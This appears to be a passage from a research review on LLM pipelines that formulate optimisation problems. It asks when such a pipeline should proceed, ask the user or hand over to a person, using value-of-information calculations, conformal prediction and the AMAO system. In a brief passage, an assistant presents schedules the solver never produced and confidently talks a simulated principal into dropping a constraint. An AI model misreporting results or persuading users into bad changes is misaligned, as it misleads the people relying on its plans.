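Two verdicts are enough here because the list is short. A yes-or-no answer isn't guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, so finding one rule among 1,000 may take ten plans or more. The owner could reveal the rule in one sentence by saying that a customer has ordered five tables.

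The method can also go wrong if the real rule isn't on the list. Suppose the owner rejects the plan for 5 tables and 14 chairs because it leaves no time for repairs. The program would infer that one of the two rules limiting chairs holds, and add a false constraint to the formulation. Asking her for a reason whenever she rejects a plan would reduce this risk.

### What a plan can hide

A plan may satisfy a missing requirement by luck, so a user's approval of one plan doesn't show that the formulation is complete. If a table earned 70 euros instead of 50, tables would earn 17.50 euros per hour, and the best plan for 40 hours would be 10 tables. The owner would rightly approve it, and the order would stay out of the formulation. If the profit on a table later fell back to 50 euros and she reused the formulation, the best plan would be 20 chairs.

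Udell proposes that software suggest scenarios that might break a model. Here, the system could show the owner the plan for a week in which tables earn less, and she would see that it no longer includes any tables. The solver runs would resemble those in the automated solution checks, but a person who knows about the order would judge the results.

Other requirements concern something the plan doesn't display. The customer may need the tables by Wednesday, but a plan that shows only a weekly total of 5 tables and 10 chairs looks fine even if the workshop makes the chairs first.

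Size is a more common difficulty. The workshop plan has two numbers, but the largest model in the OptiChat tests has 14,880 variables. Nobody will read that many values, and a summary may leave out the one that would have made the user object. Listing the largest changes from last week's plan would help, because the user is unlikely to miss a line like "tables: 5 last week, none this week".

People can overlook things even in a short plan. In the two identical options for the Ortega parent, the solver had moved a training centre with five students from 7:50 to 8:40. This lowered the peak from 2,565 students to 2,560 but raised the average change from 11.5 to 14.5 minutes, because the average counts every school equally. Neither the assistant nor the simulated parent remarked on the move, although the table had only ten rows.

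The assistant may also describe the plan wrongly. When it had to interpret the solver's raw output itself, it sometimes presented a schedule that the solver hadn't produced, so the user reacted to the wrong plan. Drossman and colleagues prevented this by having a fixed program turn the output into a readable schedule.

A user can also approve a bad change because the assistant explains it confidently. In another conversation, an assistant that wrote its own code suggested leaving some schools without a start time to show how tight the schedule was. The simulated principal agreed, and the assistant rewrote the model so that a preschool with 225 students no longer needed a start time. A real principal might have refused, but participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment also accepted wrong answers more readily after an assistant asked them questions. The workshop owner is more likely to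 catch the missing tables if she sees the quantities before she reads why the plan is optimal.

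## When to proceed, ask or hand over to a person

Answering a question or reviewing a draft plan takes the workshop owner some time, and often nothing is missing from her description. A pipeline therefore needs a rule for when to go ahead with its default, when to ask her, and when to pass the problem to someone else.

### Weighing a question against its cost

Let p be the chance that the default is wrong, L the loss if the owner acts on it, r the chance that an answer corrects the mistake, and c the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is pL. With a question, the mistake survives only if the answer fails to correct it, so the expected cost is pL(1 − r) + c. Asking is cheaper when

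```
p × L × r > c
```

Suppose the pipeline assumes by default that the workshop has no orders for tables, but there is a 10% chance that it has one. If the customer gets no tables, the owner loses 400 euros, even after counting the extra profit on chairs. When asked about orders, she remembers an existing one 90% of the time. Asking is therefore worth 0.1 × 400 × 0.9 = 36 euros, well above the 5 euros of her time that it takes. If the chance of an order were only 1%, asking would be worth 3.60 euros and the pipeline should proceed without asking. The break-even chance is about 1.4%.

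This rule assumes that an answer never turns a correct default into a wrong one. In the earlier example where 98 of 100 dispatchers want the courier to return, trusting answers that are 95% reliable would create more mistakes than it fixed, unless the pipeline confirmed any surprising answer.

The rule is a simple case of the value of information, an idea that decision theorists developed in the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to conversations with LLMs. The method calculates the expected value of the best action now, then the expected value of the best action after each possible answer to a question. The difference is the gain from asking. The system subtracts a penalty for asking and chooses the question with the largest net gain. If no question has a positive net gain, it acts.

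The full calculation gives a different result from the simple rule when a cautious plan is available. In the workshop, 20 chairs are worth 600 euros without an order and 150 with one, while 5 tables and 10 chairs are worth 550 either way.

| Chance of an order | 20 chairs | 5 tables, 10 chairs | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €555 | €550 | €36 |
| 20% | €510 | €550 | €32 |

At 20%, the question would be worth 72 euros under the simple rule, but the pipeline can avoid most of the risk by making the tables anyway. This works only if it has already identified a possible order for about five tables, so a cautious plan helps more with visible gaps in the description than with requirements the description gives no sign of.

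Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative kept asking until the LLM's confidence passed a fixed threshold, regardless of what was at stake. In a test that mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, the same level of doubt justified more questions about the disease. When the penalty per question was low, the new method scored 14.14 on this test, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold.

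The LLM supplies all the probabilities in this method, though, and any possibility it leaves out is treated as impossible. The animal came from a list of 100 and the disease from a list of 15, but no such list exists for a workshop's requirements.

### Gaps that do not change the plan

Suppose the owner had left out the profit on a chair and the LLM guessed 30 euros. A table earns 12.50 euros per hour and a chair takes 2 hours, so the plan to make 20 chairs is right as long as a chair earns more than 25 euros. Asking for the exact figure would improve the profit forecast but wouldn't change the plan.

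A solver can find gaps in the description by assuming that some fact is different and comparing the draft plan with the best plan under that assumption.

| If this were true | Best plan | Loss from making 20 chairs |
|---|---|---|
| A chair earns €40 | 20 chairs | €0 |
| A chair earns €24 | 10 tables | €20 |
| A chair earns €20 | 10 tables | €100 |
| A customer has ordered 5 chairs | 20 chairs | €0 |
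| The assistant has 8 hours free on Saturday | 24 chairs | €120 |
| A customer has ordered 5 tables | 5 tables, 10 chairs | €400 |

The last column gives L for each gap. L differs from the influence measure in SAILOR, which mainly tracks the optimal value and made no clear difference when the system used it to rank questions. If a chair earned 40 euros instead of 30, the optimal value would rise from 600 to 800 euros, but the owner would lose nothing by following the draft.

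The solver can calculate the loss only for alternatives that someone lists. An LLM could suggest orders and overtime from general knowledge, but the calculation still omits the loss from any unlisted requirement.

### Estimating the chance of an omission

The hardest number to estimate is p. A developer might start with a 10% chance of a forgotten order, then lower it to 1% after seeing that the back-translation matches, five formulations agree and every solution test passes. Asking the question would then be worth 3.60 euros instead of 36, and the pipeline would stop asking it.

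The workshop message passes text-only checks at the same rate whether or not its sender has an order, so passing them leaves the chance of an omission at 10%. It does make a translation error less likely. A pipeline should therefore keep separate estimates for translation errors and omissions, and lower only the translation-error estimate when text-only checks agree.

Evidence about omissions has to come from the outcomes of earlier plans. If users corrected 20 of the last 200 plans because of something they hadn't mentioned, 10% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a new plan will need correcting for the same reason. The order book may also show how often the workshop has tables on order.

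A short run of plans without omissions is weak evidence that omissions are rare. If one plan in ten has an omission, there is still a 4% chance that 30 plans in a row have none. A developer would need about 215 plans in a row without an omission to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the 1.4% at which the question stops being worthwhile. Some users also never notice or report a problem, so counting corrections underestimates the rate. A developer can reduce this bias by choosing, say, one job in 20 at random and going through a full list of questions with the user.

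### AMAO's decision to accept or clarify

Checking the text can improve the estimate for visible gaps. AMAO, the system that She and colleagues tested on descriptions with inserted errors, includes such a check. One LLM drafts a corrected description. A verifier, GPT-5.5, then reads only the original. It accepts the description if the text alone determines every correction. Otherwise, it returns "clarify" and lists the information needed.

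The verifier classified 82.85% of the 414 test descriptions correctly. That is only slightly better than the 78.02% it would have scored by always asking, because 323 of the descriptions lacked necessary information. It accepted 14 of the 16 sufficient descriptions based on NL4Opt, but only 7 of the 19 based on NLP4LP, a collection from textbooks and lecture notes.

Of the 94 descriptions the verifier accepted, 37 needed clarification. Acceptance lowered the chance of a gap from 78% to 39%, so it is evidence that a description is complete, but not enough to rely on. The workshop message would probably pass too, since the verifier checks only for issues that the text expresses.

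The paper's results allow a rough test of whether asking only some users for clarification works better than asking everyone. Combining recorded results from separate runs, She and colleagues found 195 correct solutions without clarification, 303 when the verifier selected which users to ask, and 318 when every insufficient description got clarification. If questions don't change the results for sufficient descriptions, as they assumed, asking everyone would also give 318.

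Compared with asking everyone, the verifier spared 94 users a conversation but lost 15 correct solutions. If a conversation costs 5 euros, this saves 470 euros, or about 31 euros per lost solution. Asking everyone is better if a wrong solution costs more than that. The researchers deliberately filled the test descriptions with errors, so selective questioning would look better on ordinary requests if fewer of them had gaps.

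### Six kinds of answer

When the verifier returns "clarify", a repair agent, also GPT-5.5, takes over. At each turn it asks questions, finalises the description or escalates the issue. It keeps a ledger that marks each fact as unknown, partial, conflicting, unverified, supported or unavailable. It may finalise the description only when the user's answers support every required fact it knows about. It escalates when the user can't get an essential fact or when issues remain after five replies.

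A simulated user responded to the 323 insufficient descriptions in six different ways.

| The user's answers | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| Complete from the start | 296 repaired (91.6%) |
| Partial, with the rest later | 295 repaired (91.3%) |
| Uncertain, then checked against records | 296 repaired (91.6%) |
| From the wrong record, then from the current one | 291 repaired (90.1%) |
| Conflicting, then settled by the current record | 287 repaired (88.9%) |
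| Unavailable | 323 escalated (100%) |

Bad first answers did little harm because the agent asked again and the simulated user then supplied the right fact. The repairable cases took 1.81 replies on average, which is good evidence that the agent doesn't just accept the first figure it's given. Unlike the simulated user, though, a real planner may never find the current record.

Most failures happened after the agent had obtained the facts. It repaired 97.9% of the required facts but produced a fully correct description in only 90.7% of repairable cases. Of the 134 finished descriptions that failed, 97 contained a new error and 75 had lost correct information; some had both problems. In the workshop, this would be like adding the five tables but dropping the 40-hour limit.

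In a smaller test, the researchers removed the instruction to preserve correct content. The agent then repaired 99.4% of the facts, but only 84.0% of the descriptions were fully correct. Five runs of the complete system on the same cases ranged from 86.7% to 98.7%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The agent also had considerable help. The descriptions it received were selected using reference labels, not the verifier's output. Its questions came from a list that an LLM had written with access to the full problem, and the program matched them to the verifier's report. The 90.7% therefore measures how well the agent uses answers more than how well it works out what to ask. The perfect escalation result is also limited, because the simulated user said outright that the information was unavailable, while a real user might guess.

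### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Some systems set their threshold for asking using examples in which people have revealed what they wanted. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced this approach for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, an LLM proposes four actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The LLM then gives each option a probability. The robot acts if only one option passes the threshold and asks for help if several do.

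The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works in four steps.

1. Collect N past instructions, each labelled with the option the person really wanted.
2. Give each instruction a score of 1 minus the probability the LLM assigned to that option.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, ε. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
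4. For a new instruction, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If the new instruction comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. So the options kept will include the right one with probability at least 1 − ε, even if the LLM's probabilities are badly wrong.

The 100 dispatchers show how the labels help. Suppose the LLM is always 95% confident that the courier must return, although 40 of the 100 want no return. The score is 0.05 for the 60 who want a return and 0.95 for the other 40. For an error rate of 10%, q is the 91st-lowest score, 0.95. The system therefore keeps every reading with a probability of at least 5%. Both readings meet that threshold, so the system asks every dispatcher. Five formulations that all included a return would not have shown that it needed to ask.

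But the guarantee holds only on average over users. Suppose five of 100 workshop owners have an order for tables. For every message, the LLM gives a 99% probability to "nothing is missing" and 1% to "an option not listed here". Ninety-five scores are then 0.01 and five are 0.99, so the threshold q, which is the 91st-lowest score, is 0.01. Only "nothing is missing" passes, and the system asks nobody. It is right for 95% of the owners, more than the guaranteed 90%, but all five owners with orders get the wrong plan. If the allowed error rate were 3%, q would be 0.99 and the system would ask everyone.

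Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label. In simulations with a target of 85% success, their method came closer to the target overall than the alternatives. In a kitchen task, replacing Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, a less suitable model, left the success rate almost the same because the robot asked for help more often, in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

The guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the labelled ones, the labels record what people really wanted, and people answer correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) criticises the last assumption and tries to make questions easier to answer.

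*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to guarantee that a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions. In a simplified version, a developer with 99 past conversations and a target of 90% would choose the smallest number of questions that would have been enough in at least 90 of them. A higher target generally means more questions. A person can judge what was "enough", so the framework doesn't need a stored correct answer. But a judge who reads only the conversation would approve one in which the table order never came up.

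*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) addresses the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. In its test of a medical model that kept learning during use, the running error rate stayed within the chosen limit in all 20 runs at each of three limits. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) adds learning to a robot's options but still needs a labelled calibration set.

The meaning of the labels matters more here than the version of the method a developer uses. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) calibrated its detector on 40 requests that people had labelled "ambiguous" or "non-ambiguous". Such labels record how a request looks to a reader, whereas the method of Ren and colleagues requires labels that record what the user intended. A reader would probably label the workshop message "non-ambiguous", and a detector calibrated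 on such labels would learn to let it through. A useful calibration set for the workshop would require owners to report, after seeing or using their plans, what their messages had left out.

### Who should receive an unresolved issue

A human reviewer may do no better than a machine if both have only the same incomplete description. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) has several LLMs debate an exam question and sends it to human review if their combined probabilities leave more than one plausible answer. On one group of subjects, this would have flagged 81.9% of the cases in which the LLMs agreed on a wrong answer. A human expert can often work out the answer to an exam question from the text, but can't tell from the workshop message alone that a customer has ordered five tables.

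An expert who reads only the description faces the same limit as an automated text check, although years of experience may help them notice more gaps. A consultant who reads the 100 identical routing requests and always requires a return will be right for 60, just like the pipeline. If the consultant phones the dispatchers, the new information comes from the calls rather than from experience.

Suppose the workshop assistant typed the message, and only the owner takes orders. With a 10% chance of an order and a loss of 400 euros, the possible recipients compare as follows.

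| Recipient | Chance of correcting the mistake | Cost | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger LLM with the same message | 0% | €0.10 | −€0.10 |
| A consultant with the same message | 0% | €60 | −€60 |
| The assistant | 20% | €5 | €3 |
| The owner | 90% | €10 | €26 |

Asking the owner is much better than asking the assistant, which is still better than asking nobody. A stronger LLM is useful for a different problem, where the task is hard but the text contains everything needed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies when a weaker model should hand a task to a stronger one.

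Experiments often leave out users who don't know the answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), for example, the instructions tell a simulated user that it knows exactly what it meant. AMAO covers missing knowledge, but it only returns the unresolved issues "for human resolution". A firm has to decide who should resolve each kind of issue. Questions about orders might go to whoever takes them, and questions about working hours to whoever sets the shifts. Perhaps only the customer knows whether late tables are acceptable.

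Sometimes people disagree because they want different things. A sales manager may want five tables this week while a production manager wants every hour spent on chairs. No record can settle that dispute, unlike in AMAO's conflicting condition, where one record is outdated and the user eventually identifies the current one. A compromise of three tables would leave the customer two short. The solver can show that making all five lowers this week's profit by 50 euros, but someone with authority over both managers has to decide whether keeping the customer is worth that loss.

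*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) allows for this by treating authorisation separately from belief when it calculates the value of a question. The system may learn nothing new about the workshop from a manager's "yes" but still need it as permission to go ahead.

### Decisions that are costly or hard to undo

If the loss were 40,000 euros instead of 400, a 5-euro question would be worthwhile at any chance of error above one in 7,200. To show that the true rate was lower, a workshop would need records of more than 21,000 plans without an omission. No workshop has these, so the estimated chance of error can't justify going ahead without asking. A sensible policy would require approval for every plan above a certain value, even if the pipeline has found no gap.

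The approver needs to see what could be wrong. An issue about the workshop plan might read: "Nobody has confirmed whether any tables are on order this week. Without an order, the best plan is 20 chairs for €600. With an order for five, it is 5 tables and 10 chairs for €550." The owner can settle this in a few seconds, whereas a request to approve an "optimal" plan gives her much less information.

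The opposite applies when a decision is easy to reverse. If the owner can change the plan on Monday morning at a cost of 20 euros, the question about orders is worth only 0.1 × 20 × 0.9 = 1.80 euros, so the pipeline can draft the plan without asking. Once she is about to cut the wood, the loss is 400 euros again and the question is worth its cost. The best time to ask is often just before the owner commits to the plan.

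*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared humans and LLMs and found that when people working together did ask for clarification, they mostly acted first and then asked whether they had done the right thing. The LLMs did not follow this pattern.

### Too many questions

A user may object that a system that keeps asking questions defeats the purpose of automation, and the experiments partly support this. AMAO's verifier would have put questions to the people who wrote 320 of the 414 descriptions. In a food-sorting task with a success target of 75%, the robot built by Ren and colleagues asked for help in 92% of trials. The comparison of humans and LLMs found that people don't often ask when language is ambiguous. It suggests that many such questions would be of little use, but it did not measure this.

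The decision rule excludes questions that can't change the plan or aren't worth the user's effort to answer. Developers can also reduce that effort. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) tells the LLM to ask one concise question at a time, not to repeat earlier ones, and not to ask about anything it can look up with its tools. The workshop pipeline could check the order book first and ask only whether the book is complete.

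Grouping questions may help too. AMAO's repair agent can ask about several facts in one turn. Limiting it to one fact per turn raised the average number of replies on a smaller set of tasks from 1.43 to 2.17, and fewer descriptions ended up correct.

Reusing answers can save even more. Suppose the owner's answer about standing orders stays valid for ten weeks. The 5-euro question then costs 50 cents per weekly plan, and asking it gains 3.60 euros a week even if the chance of a standing order is only 1%. Customers cancel standing orders and place new ones, so the pipeline should record the date of the answer and ask again when the answer expires.

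LLMs left to decide when to ask often stop asking too early, as the OR-Clarify tests found, and a general instruction to be careful could produce pointless questions instead. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) trains LLMs to weigh their confidence against stated costs when deciding whether to escalate. A developer can also have ordinary code make the decision by multiplying losses from the solver by chances from past jobs, and use the LLM only to suggest possible gaps and word the questions.

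The owner used the pipeline because she can't write the mathematics or run a solver, and it still does both for her. A human specialist would also have asked her about orders.
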